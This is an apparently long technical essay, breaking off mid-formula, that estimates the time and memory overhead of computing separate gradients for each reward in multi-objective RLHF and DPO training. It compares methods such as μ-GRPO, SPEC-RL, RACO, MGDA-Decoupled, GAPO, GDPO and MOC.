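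Putting each reward model on its own GPU doesn't by itself make scoring faster. A model that takes 5 seconds on all eight training GPUs would take about 40 on one, so eight reward models on eight extra GPUs would finish in about 40 seconds, the same as if they took turns on the original eight. The extra GPUs can, however, score early responses while the policy generates the rest, so most of the 40 seconds can overlap with generation. They also make the extra gradients cost more in rent, because the eight scoring GPUs sit idle during the 93 seconds of extra backward passes unless the program gives them other work.

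*SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to judge eight qualities of each response, including correctness, fluency and tone. The model rates each quality in a separate request, writing a justification before giving a score from 0 to 5. Scoring a batch of 32 prompts with eight responses each therefore takes 2,048 requests.

How long the step waits depends on how many requests the judge's service can handle at once. Suppose each reply takes 30 seconds. If the service can handle 256 requests at once, judging eight qualities takes 240 seconds, and the ceiling on the overhead is 44 per cent. With capacity for all 2,048 requests, judging takes 30 seconds and there is no ceiling. Sending each response to the judge as soon as the policy finishes it can shorten the wait, but the step must still wait for the verdicts on the last responses. Zhi and colleagues name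 the judge's latency as a limitation of their method but give no timings.

Putting all eight criteria into one request cuts the number of requests to 256. Compared with equally weighted separate ratings, this lowered the average over seven benchmarks from 48.5 to 45.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 62.2 to 61.7 for Qwen3-8B. The combined request returns only one overall score, which isn't enough to compute a separate gradient for each objective. Asking for eight scores in one reply would keep the objectives separate with the same 256 requests, though the judge's assessment of one quality might then affect its scores for the others.

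Tests of generated code can be slow, but one run can supply several rewards. In *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code using four rewards: passing the tests, staying within the time limit, avoiding bugs and keeping to a suitable length. One test run can supply the first three, and counting tokens supplies the fourth, so the waiting time doesn't grow with the number of rewards. Ordinary processors can also test early programs while the GPUs generate others. A program that hangs delays training more if it arrives last, because the step has to wait until the time limit expires.

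Rule-based rewards, such as checks on format or length, take almost no time to compute, and a complex instruction can contain many of them. But a training method can add much more computation for each rule. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns each reward's advantage to the tokens that matter for it. The method finds those tokens by running the policy on its own response again, with and without the information that the rule checks, and comparing the two sets of predictions. That takes at least one more forward pass per reward, about as much arithmetic as running a reward model of the policy's size. The overhead of separate gradients would then be at most 200 per cent, even though the rules themselves need almost no computation.

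### Storing and comparing more gradients

A larger K also requires storing more gradients. In the earlier example of a 7-billion-parameter model sharded over eight GPUs, scalarised training takes 14 GB per GPU before activations, and each further gradient takes 1.75 GB. Eight objectives bring the total to 26 GB. With 32 objectives it reaches 68 GB, which leaves 12 GB of an 80 GB GPU for activations and logits.

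The program can move finished gradients to the computer's main memory. Moving 1.75 GB takes less than a tenth of a second at 25 GB per second, a realistic speed for the connection. But to finish the gradients one at a time, the program has to process the whole batch for one objective before it starts the next. It can't keep the activations of a whole batch that long, so it must repeat the forward pass for each objective. This raises f from 2/3 to 1 and the ceiling in the example from 267 to 400 per cent.

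The number of comparisons grows faster than the number of gradients. K gradients form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a method that measures the angle between every pair needs 28 inner products for eight objectives and 496 for 32. Each inner product takes about 2P operations, so all 496 take as much arithmetic as training on about 165 tokens. Reading the gradients from memory takes longer, about a millisecond per pair on eight H100s. For 32 objectives, this would add about half a second, compared with 413 seconds for the extra backward passes.

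### How many rewards do training runs use?

Most recent work with several rewards uses two or three. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a vote among the model's answers with a measure of the model's certainty, and *LightningRL* (2026) combines correctness with decoding speed. *GDPO* uses two rewards for tool calling and for maths, and three for code. In *MetaAligner*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran scalarised RLHF with three objectives on one dataset and four on another. *SPARD* is unusual in using eight rewards.

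A training run can use more rewards in total than any single response receives. In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the language model LongCat-Flash on four kinds of task with six rewards. Maths and code responses each got a correctness reward and a length reward. Responses to detailed instructions got one reward for following them and another based on a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria. Other writing got a length reward, a rubric reward and a general preference reward.

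If the four kinds of task contributed equal numbers of tokens, the average token would have 2.25 objectives. A program that skipped the responses irrelevant to each objective would need the equivalent of 1.25 extra backward passes instead of 5. With an update share of 20 per cent and a shared forward pass, the overhead would be 17 per cent instead of 67 per cent. Bai and colleagues avoided this overhead by combining the rewards into a single advantage.

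In the LongCat-Flash run, a long rubric added many checks but only one objective. A generative reward model judged each rubric item as met or unmet, and the program took a weighted average. If a response failed an essential item, its whole rubric reward was zero. A longer rubric takes more time to score but adds no backward passes, so computing separate gradients for each objective takes up a smaller share of the total time.

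Treating every item as its own objective would be impractical when each prompt has its own rubric. A batch of 64 prompts with ten items each would have 640 objectives. Each response would contribute to only ten of them, so the computation would be equivalent to ten backward passes, but storing the 640 gradients for a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 9 terabytes. Developers would first have to group the items into broader objectives, such as accuracy and style.

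More rewards don't necessarily bring much more information either. Bai and colleagues measure the redundancy of a set of rewards by dividing their number by the sum of all entries in their correlation matrix, ignoring signs. Two rewards with a correlation of 0.5 score 2/3, so together they count as about 1.3 independent rewards. Eight rewards that all have this correlation with one another count as only 1.8, and no number of them would count as more than 2. Judgements of fluency, logical flow and structure, three of the eight qualities in *SPARD*, could well overlap this much. Their gradients would probably point in similar directions, and the later ones would take as long to compute as the first while adding less. (The measure also counts negative correlations as redundancy, although objectives that pull against each other are the main reason to separate gradients at all.)

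Studies that compute separate gradients in RLHF rarely use more than three objectives. Li and colleagues (in their work on Mistral), Fang and colleagues, and He and colleagues each used two, and Lu and colleagues used three. Mao and colleagues are an exception, with three rewards for tool use, four for code and five for an online shop, where the model picks out technical terms from product pages and explains them. The five shop rewards cover completeness, accuracy, coverage, customer interest and the discovery of new terms.

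Their method, MMPO, ranks the objectives and removes from each objective's gradient the parts that lie along the gradients of higher-ranked objectives. It then writes the weighted sum of the original gradients in coordinates along the resulting perpendicular directions. This step alone shouldn't change the update, because the sum already lies in the space those directions span. The change comes from clipping each coordinate to the range covered by three more gradients, which are computed from prompts with added instructions, such as a reminder to be complete.

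The results fit this reading. In a test on 1,000 products, completeness rose from 59.6 per cent with GRPO to 63.6 with the new coordinates alone, while accuracy fell from 62.5 to 61.2. Clipping raised completeness to 90.2 and accuracy to 72.8, and the full method reached 93.4 and 74.6. The size of the gain is uncertain because GRPO was about 34 points behind on completeness in this test but only about 10 points behind in the main comparison.

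Five objectives thus require eight gradients. With the times assumed here, and if the three additional gradients take as long as the others, a step with five reward models would take 81 per cent longer than with scalarised objectives. The five objectives' gradients alone would make it 46 per cent longer. The added prompts may also need their own responses, which would take more generation time. Mao and colleagues report no training times, so the overhead for more than three objectives in RLHF is still only an estimate.

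## What if rollouts are reused, overlapped with training, or absent?

Reusing rollouts or generating them faster raises the relative overhead of separate gradients, because updates then take a larger share of the time. When generation and training run at the same time on separate GPUs, an extra gradient may add no time if generation is slower, but if training is slower, it may add as large a percentage as in supervised training. Training on stored responses involves no generation, so the relative overhead is almost as high as in supervised training.

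### Several passes over each batch

In the earlier example, with 70 seconds of generation, 10 of scoring and 20 of updating, the program trains on each response once, and a second objective adds 13 per cent. PPO's clipping lets a program train on the same batch several times before the policy moves too far from the one that wrote the responses. Generation and scoring still happen once per batch. With E passes, the update share is

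$$u = \frac{E\,U}{G + S + E\,U}$$

where G, S and U are the times for generation, scoring and one pass. The parameters change between passes, so the program has to compute every objective's gradient afresh each time. The table assumes a shared forward pass (f = 2/3).

| Passes per batch | Scalarised step | Update share | Overhead, K = 2 | Overhead, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 s | 20% | 13% | 40% |
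| 2 | 120 s | 33% | 22% | 67% |
| 4 | 160 s | 50% | 33% | 100% |
| 8 | 240 s | 67% | 44% | 133% |

An extra gradient takes 13.3 seconds per pass in every row. A run of 1,000 passes would take 27.8 hours with fresh rollouts for each pass and 11.1 hours with four passes per batch of rollouts. A second objective would add 3.7 hours to either run. The shorter run may not train the model as well, because later passes reuse responses the policy has already learned from.

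Many programs instead split the batch into mini-batches and take one optimiser step on each. That also gives several updates per batch, but each response goes through training only once, so the update share stays at 20 per cent.

### Training on much older rollouts

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, took the mini-batch approach to an extreme. In their experiments, ordinary GRPO generated enough responses for four updates at a time, so a run of 4,096 updates had 1,024 generation phases. Their method, μ-GRPO, has only four. In each stage, the current model answers 32,768 prompts, and the program then makes 1,024 updates from the stored answers. Training still uses each response once, so E stays at 1, but the last update of a stage uses responses that the model generated 1,023 updates earlier.

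Fewer, larger stages save time because the program sends new weights to the generation engine four times instead of 1,024. It can also clear the optimiser's data out of GPU memory while it generates, which leaves room for more responses in parallel. Stragglers probably matter less, because they can hold up the program only once per stage.

Ordinary GRPO learns poorly from such old responses. With the usual clipping limit of 20 per cent, more and more tokens fall outside the range and stop contributing to the gradient, and accuracy stops rising. When Tian and colleagues widened the range to let probabilities grow up to fivefold or shrink without limit, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed. They traced the collapse to low-scoring responses. Repeated updates can make one token in such a response thousands of times less likely than when the model wrote it. The updates still lower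 the probabilities of the tokens after it, even though the current model would almost never write the text before them. μ-GRPO therefore drops a low-scoring response from an update if the probability of any of its tokens has fallen that far.

This rule would need some changes to handle several objectives, because a response can have a negative advantage on safety and a positive one on helpfulness. A program that computes separate gradients could drop that response from the safety pass only.

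The next table gives rollout time and total time in hours on four H200 GPUs. The last two columns show the share of time spent outside rollouts, which is the upper limit on the update share.

| Model | GRPO | μ-GRPO | Outside rollouts, GRPO | Outside rollouts, μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.1 of 22.7 | 12.7 of 18.6 | 33% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8.8 of 23.7 | 4.7 of 18.1 | 63% | 74% |
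| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.2 of 20.5 | 5.2 of 12.4 | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3 of 58.2 | 7.9 of 25.9 | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 26.0 of 61.9 | 21.4 of 51.3 | 58% | 58% |

With ordinary GRPO, rollouts took 37 to 67 per cent of the time, well below the shares in most papers on faster generation. Switching from ordinary GRPO to μ-GRPO raises the largest possible overhead of one extra gradient from 42 to 49 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 30 to 39 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B, but hardly changes it for Llama and DeepSeek.

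The true update share may have risen more than these limits did, because ordinary GRPO's time outside rollouts may include work that μ-GRPO mostly avoids. Examples are sending weights and running a separate forward pass for the old log-probabilities, which μ-GRPO's engine records during generation.

On average, μ-GRPO finished training 1.53 times as fast as ordinary GRPO, and it matched or beat GRPO's accuracy on four of the five models. On the fifth, Qwen3-8B, it scored 48.2 per cent against GRPO's 50.3. μ-GRPO also saved the most time on this model, though shorter responses may account for some of that saving. M2PO, another method for learning from old rollouts, spent 23.2 hours generating responses for the same model at the same staleness, almost three times as long as μ-GRPO. On programming problems, μ-GRPO cut training from 98.9 to 45.7 hours with nearly the same accuracy.

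### Faster rollouts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SPEC-RL*, save time by keeping text that the model would probably write again. In their main experiments they trained on 6,144 maths problems in batches of 1,024, so each problem came up again after six steps. When a problem returns, the program takes the response from the previous round and checks all its tokens in one parallel forward pass. It keeps each token with probability

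$$\min\left(1,\ \ell\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\right)$$

where the two π terms are the probabilities that the current and the earlier policy give that token. At the first token it rejects, it discards the rest, and the current policy continues from there.

Suppose ℓ = 1 and a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. The program then keeps it 80 per cent of the time. Even if every token had a 99.9 per cent chance, only 37 per cent of 1,000-token responses would survive whole. Liu and colleagues therefore set ℓ above 1, which keeps more old text but makes the responses slightly off-policy. (Even ℓ = 1 doesn't reproduce the current policy exactly. After a rejection, their published algorithm draws the next token from the policy's ordinary distribution, whereas standard speculative decoding uses a corrected one.)

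This made rollouts 2.31 times as fast on average across three models and three algorithms. For Qwen3-8B with GRPO, the model had to generate 337 million tokens instead of 1,033 million, rollouts became 2.51 times as fast, and the average test score barely changed, from 68.3 to 68.5.

SPEC-RL doesn't change scoring or updates. If it made generation in the 70/10/20 example 2.51 times as fast, generation would take 28 seconds and the whole step would take 58 seconds. The update share would rise from 20 to 35 per cent, and the overhead of a second objective would rise from 13 to 23 per cent. If training also made four passes over each batch, the update share would reach 68 per cent and the overhead would reach 45 per cent, which is about two thirds of the supervised level.

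### Generating and training at the same time

A developer can also divide the GPUs into two pools that work simultaneously. One generates and scores responses for later updates while the other trains on responses that are already finished. If G now includes scoring, and the program computes m extra gradients, a step takes

$$\max\big(G,\ (1 + m f)\,U\big)$$

Suppose eight GPUs take 100 seconds to generate a batch and eight others take 60 seconds to train on one. An extra gradient with f = 2/3 takes 40 seconds. With two objectives, training takes 100 seconds and finishes just as the next batch is ready, so the second gradient adds no time to the step. A third objective raises training to 140 seconds and lengthens the step by 40 per cent.

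When training already takes longer than generating rollouts, before any gradients are added, overlapping the two hides none of the added time. The step takes as long as the update, so each extra gradient adds its full 67 per cent, as in supervised training. The same two pools could therefore have no overhead in one run and 67 per cent in another with shorter responses.

An overhead of zero also depends on the training GPUs having idle time to begin with. With one objective, all eight are idle for 40 of every 100 seconds. Generation takes 8 × 100 = 800 GPU-seconds and training takes 8 × 60 = 480, for a total of 1,280. If the developer moved two GPUs from training to generation, both stages would finish in 80 seconds. The table compares the fixed division of GPUs with an ideal one, assuming that twice as many GPUs do the work in half the time.

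| Objectives | Step, 8 + 8 GPUs | Overhead | Step, best division of 16 GPUs | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 s | | 80 s | |
| 2 | 100 s | 0% | 100 s | 25% |
| 3 | 140 s | 40% | 120 s | 50% |
| 4 | 180 s | 80% | 140 s | 75% |

The last column matches the formula for synchronous training if u is training's share of GPU time (480/1,280, or 37.5 per cent). Overlap changes when the extra work happens, but it still uses GPUs that could otherwise have shortened the step.

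Developers can't always use the idle time. A large model may need a minimum number of GPUs for each pool, and the best split of GPUs between pools changes as responses grow longer during training. Gaps of a few seconds between updates are also hard to fill with other jobs. Computing extra gradients within these gaps adds almost no training time.

Tian and colleagues measured how long training GPUs were idle for lack of responses in one asynchronous set-up, with two H200 GPUs for rollouts and two for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With GRPO, the training GPUs were idle 24.2 per cent of the time, and the run took 22.3 hours. With μ-GRPO, which can use much older responses, they were idle only 0.6 per cent of the time, and the run took 17.4 hours and reached almost the same accuracy.

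These figures allow a rough estimate for two objectives. If the training GPUs spent all their working time on updates, they worked for 16.9 hours with GRPO and 17.3 with μ-GRPO. A second gradient with f = 2/3 would raise both to between 28 and 29 hours. Total run time would grow by about 26 per cent for GRPO and 66 per cent for μ-GRPO. μ-GRPO would lose its advantage of nearly five hours, because the extra passes would fill the time that GRPO had spent waiting.

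Waiting for rollouts can be a much larger problem with other workloads. In *Breaking Entropy Bounds*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe generation as the main bottleneck even in the asynchronous training of recent Qwen models. Their tasks include long reasoning, with up to 64,000 tokens per response, and software engineering, with up to 200 turns and 128,000 tokens.

Small extra modules can speed up generation by drafting the next three tokens for the model to check, so it can produce up to four tokens per forward pass. The rule for accepting or rejecting drafts leaves the model's output distribution unchanged, so the method doesn't make the rollouts any more off-policy. Training the modules directly to maximise the number of accepted tokens keeps acceptance high when the policy becomes less certain of its next word. The method made steps 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast and rollouts up to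 2.4 times as fast.

These speed-ups also put an upper limit on how long training took. An asynchronous step can't be shorter than its training phase, so where steps became 1.8 times as fast, training took at most 1/1.8, or 56 per cent, of the original step. If training ran on its own GPUs, a second gradient with f = 2/3 would have raised its share to at most 93 per cent of the original step and added no time. After the speed-up, training may fill the whole step, and the same gradient could then lengthen the step by up to 67 per cent.

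### Training without rollouts

μ-GRPO can even learn from responses that all come from the starting model. In a test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one stage instead of four, it reached an average accuracy of 45.7 per cent, compared with 48.0 for four stages and 47.3 for ordinary GRPO. A developer could store those responses and use them in many training runs, which would then need no generation of their own.

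Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, works with stored responses from the outset. It needs no reward model during training. Its data consist of prompts with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and its loss for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

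where π is the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training, and β controls how far the model may move from that copy. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

A DPO step takes 6P operations per token for the update and 2P for a forward pass through the frozen copy. The update accounts for about 75 per cent of the operations, and an extra gradient with a shared forward pass adds 50 per cent to the total. Because the frozen copy never changes, its probabilities can be computed once before training and stored. The update then accounts for nearly 100 per cent of the operations, and the extra gradient adds 67 per cent, the same as in supervised training.

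These percentages apply to a much shorter step. If the 20-second update from the earlier example were a complete DPO step, a second objective would lengthen it to 33 seconds, compared with 113 for the RLHF step. So DPO with separate gradients can take far less time than RLHF with a single gradient, although the two methods may not produce equally good models.

### When objectives share their preference pairs

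Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, use separate DPO gradients in their method, RACO. In one of their tasks, each Reddit post comes with two summaries. Human judges choose the winner on quality, and the shorter summary wins on conciseness. Both objectives therefore use the same pair of summaries, and the winners differ in 60 per cent of the 92,858 examples.

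RACO builds on CAGrad, which starts from the weighted sum of the gradients and adds a correction of limited length to help the objective that would improve least. The correction is also a weighted mixture of the gradients, but its weights can override the user's priorities. In one worked example, an objective that the user weighted at 5 per cent received 69 per cent of the correction. RACO caps each objective's weight in the mixture at the weight the user chose. With two objectives, Chen and colleagues find the mixture by solving a quadratic equation whose coefficients depend only on the user's weights and a few inner products, so this step takes almost no time.

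RACO's extra computation comes from the backward passes. The published algorithm computes each objective's gradient over the whole batch, which should add 50 to 67 per cent if the objectives share a forward pass. When the same summary is better on both quality and conciseness, the two objectives have identical losses and gradients for that pair. A program could therefore run one backward pass over these pairs, which make up 40 per cent of the total, and two over the other 60 per cent. With stored reference probabilities, this would reduce the overhead from 67 to 40 per cent.

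RACO gave better trade-offs between quality and conciseness than a plain weighted sum of the losses on both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. With 80 per cent of the weight on quality, every method improved Llama's quality, but only RACO also improved its conciseness. Chen and colleagues also tested helpfulness and harmlessness, comparing RACO with two other methods on four models, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. RACO's win rate was above 50 per cent in all eight comparisons when helpfulness had 80 per cent of the weight, but in only five of the eight when the weights were equal.

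The RACO experiments trained a separate model for each of five weightings. At an overhead of 67 per cent, five RACO runs take as long as about eight weighted-sum runs, so a comparison at equal training time would include three more weightings for the weighted sum. A developer would then have more models to choose from, though the extra ones might not improve both objectives as RACO did.

### When each objective has its own pairs

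*MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) builds a separate set of response pairs for each of four objectives: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The pairs come from UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, each scored from 1 to 5 on every objective. Each objective's set contains the pairs whose scores on that objective differ. At every training step, the program draws one mini-batch from each set and uses it to compute that objective's gradient.

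Because each objective has its own data, the relative overhead is close to zero even though the step contains no generation. The main remaining overhead is memory. For Gemma-2-2b (2.6 billion parameters), the larger of the two models used by Vári-Kakas and colleagues, three more gradients occupy about 16 GB. They describe the time to compute the inner products as negligible.

The step still takes much more computation than a step of ordinary DPO. A program that ranks responses by their total score needs only one mini-batch per step, so it does a quarter of the computation at the same batch size.

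The four sets also draw on the same responses, so sharing forward passes can save computation. One prompt can yield up to six pairs for each objective, or 24 in all. A program that treats the pairs separately processes 48 responses at 6P operations per token, a total of 288P. Running the four distinct responses through one shared forward pass and four backward passes would take 4 × 18P, or 72P, a quarter of the original arithmetic. A scalarised update on the same four responses takes 24P, so the relative overhead would be 200 per cent. However, all of a prompt's pairs would have to be in the same batch, which makes the batches less varied.

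MGDA-Decoupled counters MGDA's bias towards objectives with short gradients by dividing each gradient by its objective's loss before finding the weights. It then applies the weights to the original gradients. If two gradients are perpendicular and equally long, but one objective's loss is three times the other's, MGDA weights the objectives equally, while MGDA-Decoupled gives the one with the larger loss 90 per cent of the weight.

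GPT-4o compared the trained models' responses with the highest-rated responses in the dataset. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Training | Gemma-2-2b | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.8 | −64.1 |
| DPO on total scores | 14.6 | −62.3 |
| Separate pairs, equal weights | 14.8 | −60.1 |
| Separate pairs, MGDA with gradients of equal length | 14.4 | −60.1 |
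| Separate pairs, MGDA-Decoupled | 16.0 | −59.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled did best on both models, but it beat equal weights by only 1.2 and 0.7 points. It was also ahead on each of the four objectives for both models, by 0.3 to 1.4 points. The significance tests compare each method with the starting model, so they don't show that MGDA-Decoupled is better than equal weights. Vári-Kakas and colleagues suggest that the gains would be larger for objectives that conflict more than these, since honesty and truthfulness, for instance, often favour the same response. The method adds so little computation that even a gain of about one point could justify it, if the objectives already have separate pairs.

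## Can the objectives be balanced without a full backward pass for each?

One backward pass can apply any set of weights to the objectives, so separate gradients are useful only for choosing the weights. A program can choose them with less computation by using the last layer's gradients, the advantages, or measurements from earlier steps. Most of these methods would add less than 10 per cent to an RLHF step. They all lose some information about how the objectives interact through the model's parameters, and there is little evidence on how useful that information is.

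### Applying the weights in one pass

Let $A_t^k$ be the advantage of token t on objective k, and $g_k$ the gradient of that objective. In the basic form of the policy gradient, the weighted sum of the gradients is

$$\sum_k w_k g_k = \sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t^k\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\sum_k w_k A_t^k\Big)\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Every objective multiplies its advantages by the same $\nabla\log\pi$. Once the weights are known, a program can therefore sum the weighted advantages for each token and compute the exact combined gradient in one backward pass. This works for fixed weights and for the weights that MGDA and PCGrad produce. It doesn't work for methods that treat parts of the network differently, such as Modular Gradient Surgery, because one pass applies the same weights to every layer.

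PPO's clipping breaks the equality. Let $\rho_t$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability at generation, and ε the clipping limit. PPO replaces the advantage A in the gradient with $\rho_t I_t(A)$, where

$$I_t(A) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A > 0 \text{ and } \rho_t > 1+\epsilon, \text{ or } A < 0 \text{ and } \rho_t < 1-\epsilon \\ A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This function depends on the sign of A, so clipping a sum can give a different result from summing clipped terms. In the earlier *ORPG* example, clipping the combined advantage removed the token from the gradient, while clipping each objective before summing kept the safety term.

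The remedy is to clip each objective's term before adding them, using $\rho_t\sum_k w_k I_t(A_t^k)$ as the token's multiplier. This still takes one backward pass and gives exactly the weighted sum of the clipped gradients. The order makes no difference at the first update after generation, because no token's probability has changed yet.

### Gradients of the last layer

Li and colleagues' method, gradient-adaptive policy optimisation (GAPO), divides each objective's gradient by its length raised to a power p, then applies MGDA to the results. It updates all the parameters but computes the objectives' weights from the last layer's gradients alone.

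Li and colleagues chose this to save memory, but it also saves a lot of time, because a backward pass starts at the output and can stop after the last layer. In Mistral-7B, each of the 32 layers has about 218 million parameters, and a pass that stops after the last one takes about 1.1 billion operations per token instead of 28 billion. The repeated fraction f falls from 2/3 to about 0.03. In the example with 70 seconds of generation, 10 of scoring and 20 of updating, choosing weights for two objectives this way would add about 1 per cent to the step. Using full gradients would add 13 per cent. Only the second objective's pass would be extra, because the program could build the update directly from the full gradients.

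A program that processes the batch in pieces needs the objectives' weights before the main backward pass begins, but those weights depend on the whole batch. It could compute the last layer's gradients during the forward pass that records the old log-probabilities, since that pass covers the same responses with the same parameters. Using a separate forward pass instead would raise the overhead to about 8 per cent.

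Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on that dataset and on HH-RLHF. The same reward models provided the training rewards and the test scores. In the table, higher is better.

| Method | Helpful, PKU | Harmless, PKU | Helpful, HH | Harmless, HH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
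| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on average harm. It raises the weight on harmlessness while the model exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise, so setting the weight requires only the average scores. Li and colleagues suspect that Safe RLHF did badly because the starting model already nearly met the limit, so the weight on harmlessness quickly fell. Fast RL also adjusts the weights of the two rewards during training. It came close to MGDA on the first dataset and beat it on the second.

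GAPO did best, but the angle between the gradients probably contributed little to its result. With p = 1, both rescaled gradients have length one, and the shortest weighted average of two equally long vectors is always their midpoint. Each weight is therefore one half at every step, whatever the angle, so GAPO needs only the lengths of the two original gradients. With p = 2 and perpendicular gradients, its update points in the same direction as the plain sum of the gradients.

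Li and colleagues also describe the update in two ways. The main text applies the weights to the rescaled gradients, while an appendix applies them to the original losses. If the code followed the appendix, GAPO with p = 1 was the same as giving both losses fixed, equal weights. The table does not include a comparison with fixed, equal weights.

A second experiment gives better evidence that rescaling helps. P-GAPO scales every gradient to length one and then applies weights the user chooses. It mostly beat a weighted sum of the rewards when the helpfulness weight was 0.4 or 0.6, but did slightly worse when it was 0.2 or 0.8.

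The last layer may also give a misleading picture of the full gradients. Suppose it has one parameter, the rest of the network has another, and the two objectives have gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), with the last layer first. The last-layer gradients are identical, but the inner product of the full gradients is 1 − 4 = −3. Any weighting of the objectives looks equally good from the last layer, although putting all the weight on one objective would make the other worse. Li and colleagues' main experiments don't compare last-layer gradients with full ones, so they don't show how often this happened.

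Some evidence from supervised training suggests that such shortcuts can hurt performance. Sener and Koltun replaced the full gradients with gradients at the output of the shared layers. Nash-MTL, a later method, performed worse when it used gradients at that level.

### Normalising the rewards separately

The methods that need the least compute use only the rewards and advantages, which are computed before any backward pass begins. The simplest of them is GDPO, which normalises each reward separately before summing them all. In the notation above, it gives reward k a weight of $1/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that reward within the group of responses. The weights change from prompt to prompt, but GDPO still needs only one backward pass.

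Suppose that, within a group, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 5 and brevity scores have a standard deviation of 0.1. In a plain sum, brevity hardly affects which response gets the higher advantage. GDPO gives both scores the same influence. This can be a problem when all the responses have nearly the same length, because a difference of two tokens then counts as much as a difference of two hundred would in a group with more varied lengths.

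Advantages of equal size don't guarantee gradients of equal size. A reward for brevity may push the model towards much the same change on every prompt, ending the response sooner, so its contributions to the gradient add up. A reward for correctness may push it towards different changes on different maths problems, and these partly cancel. The brevity gradient could therefore still be much longer than the correctness gradient after GDPO. In the comparisons described earlier, GDPO sometimes scored higher than GRPO and sometimes lower.

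### What the advantages leave out

The inner product of two objectives' gradients over a batch shows exactly what a method misses if it uses only the advantages:

$$g_i \cdot g_j = \sum_s\sum_t A_s^i A_t^j\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_s\cdot\nabla\log\pi_t\big)$$

The sums run over all pairs of tokens. The last factor measures how much making one token more likely also raises the probability of another. Computing it requires differentiating the model.

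Comparing the objectives' advantages without accounting for the token gradients can reverse the conclusion. For example, suppose two tokens have gradients (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), so that raising the probability of either one also raises the other's. The first objective gives them advantages of 1 and 0, and the second gives them −0.2 and 1. The inner product of the advantages is −0.2, which suggests a conflict. But the objectives' gradients are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), whose inner product is +0.6, so a small step along either gradient improves both objectives.

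### MOC

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, use advantages in this way to train a model that users can steer. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), puts the user's preferred weights in the prompt, such as 0.3 for humour and 0.7 for helpfulness. They train the model both to score well on the weighted rewards and to keep its average rewards, after normalisation, close to the preferred weights.

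MGDA could balance these two aims, but He and colleagues consider it intractable because it would take N + 1 backward passes for N rewards. MOC therefore minimises an upper bound on the length of the combined gradient. The bound is the product of two factors, one containing only the clipped advantages, the rewards and the preferences, and the other containing the derivatives of the policy. The factor with the derivatives doesn't depend on the weights of the two aims, so MOC can leave it out and solve a small equation for the weights.

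The last step of the published proof drops a factor of $1/\pi_{\text{old}}$. This factor is above one because probabilities are below one, so the inequality seems to point the wrong way. Moving the factor into the term with the policy's derivatives would fix the proof.

A bigger problem is that the N + 1 passes were unnecessary. The gradients of both aims are weighted sums of the same N gradients. The weights are the user's preferences $p_k$ for the first aim and the gaps between the average rewards and those preferences for the second, and the program has both sets in advance. By the derivation above, two backward passes are therefore enough for any number of rewards. This requires one extra gradient, which adds 13 per cent in the 70/10/20 example.

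MOC outperformed models trained on fixed weighted sums when He et al. fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a single A6000 GPU. They measured hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that at least one of a method's results matches or exceeds. MOC reached 14.2 for humour and helpfulness, compared with 6.8 for the weighted sums, and 10.2 for harmlessness and helpfulness, compared with 9.0. The comparison favours MOC somewhat, because MOC had eleven settings of the weights and the weighted sums had only five. The extra settings can't explain the whole gap for humour and helpfulness, since Rewarded Soups, which averages the parameters of separately trained models, also had eleven and reached only 6.1.

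The main comparison shows that MOC can steer a model well. None of the methods compared used full gradients, though, so the results don't show how much worse MOC's weights are than weights computed from full gradients.

### PAMA

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, go further with a method called PAMA. They say it reduces the complexity of balancing the objectives from $O(n^2d)$ to $O(n)$, where n is the number of objectives and d the number of parameters. PAMA first sets all negative advantages to zero. It then chooses non-negative weights $c_i$, summing to one, that minimise

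$$\Big(\sum_i c_i A_i\Big)^2$$

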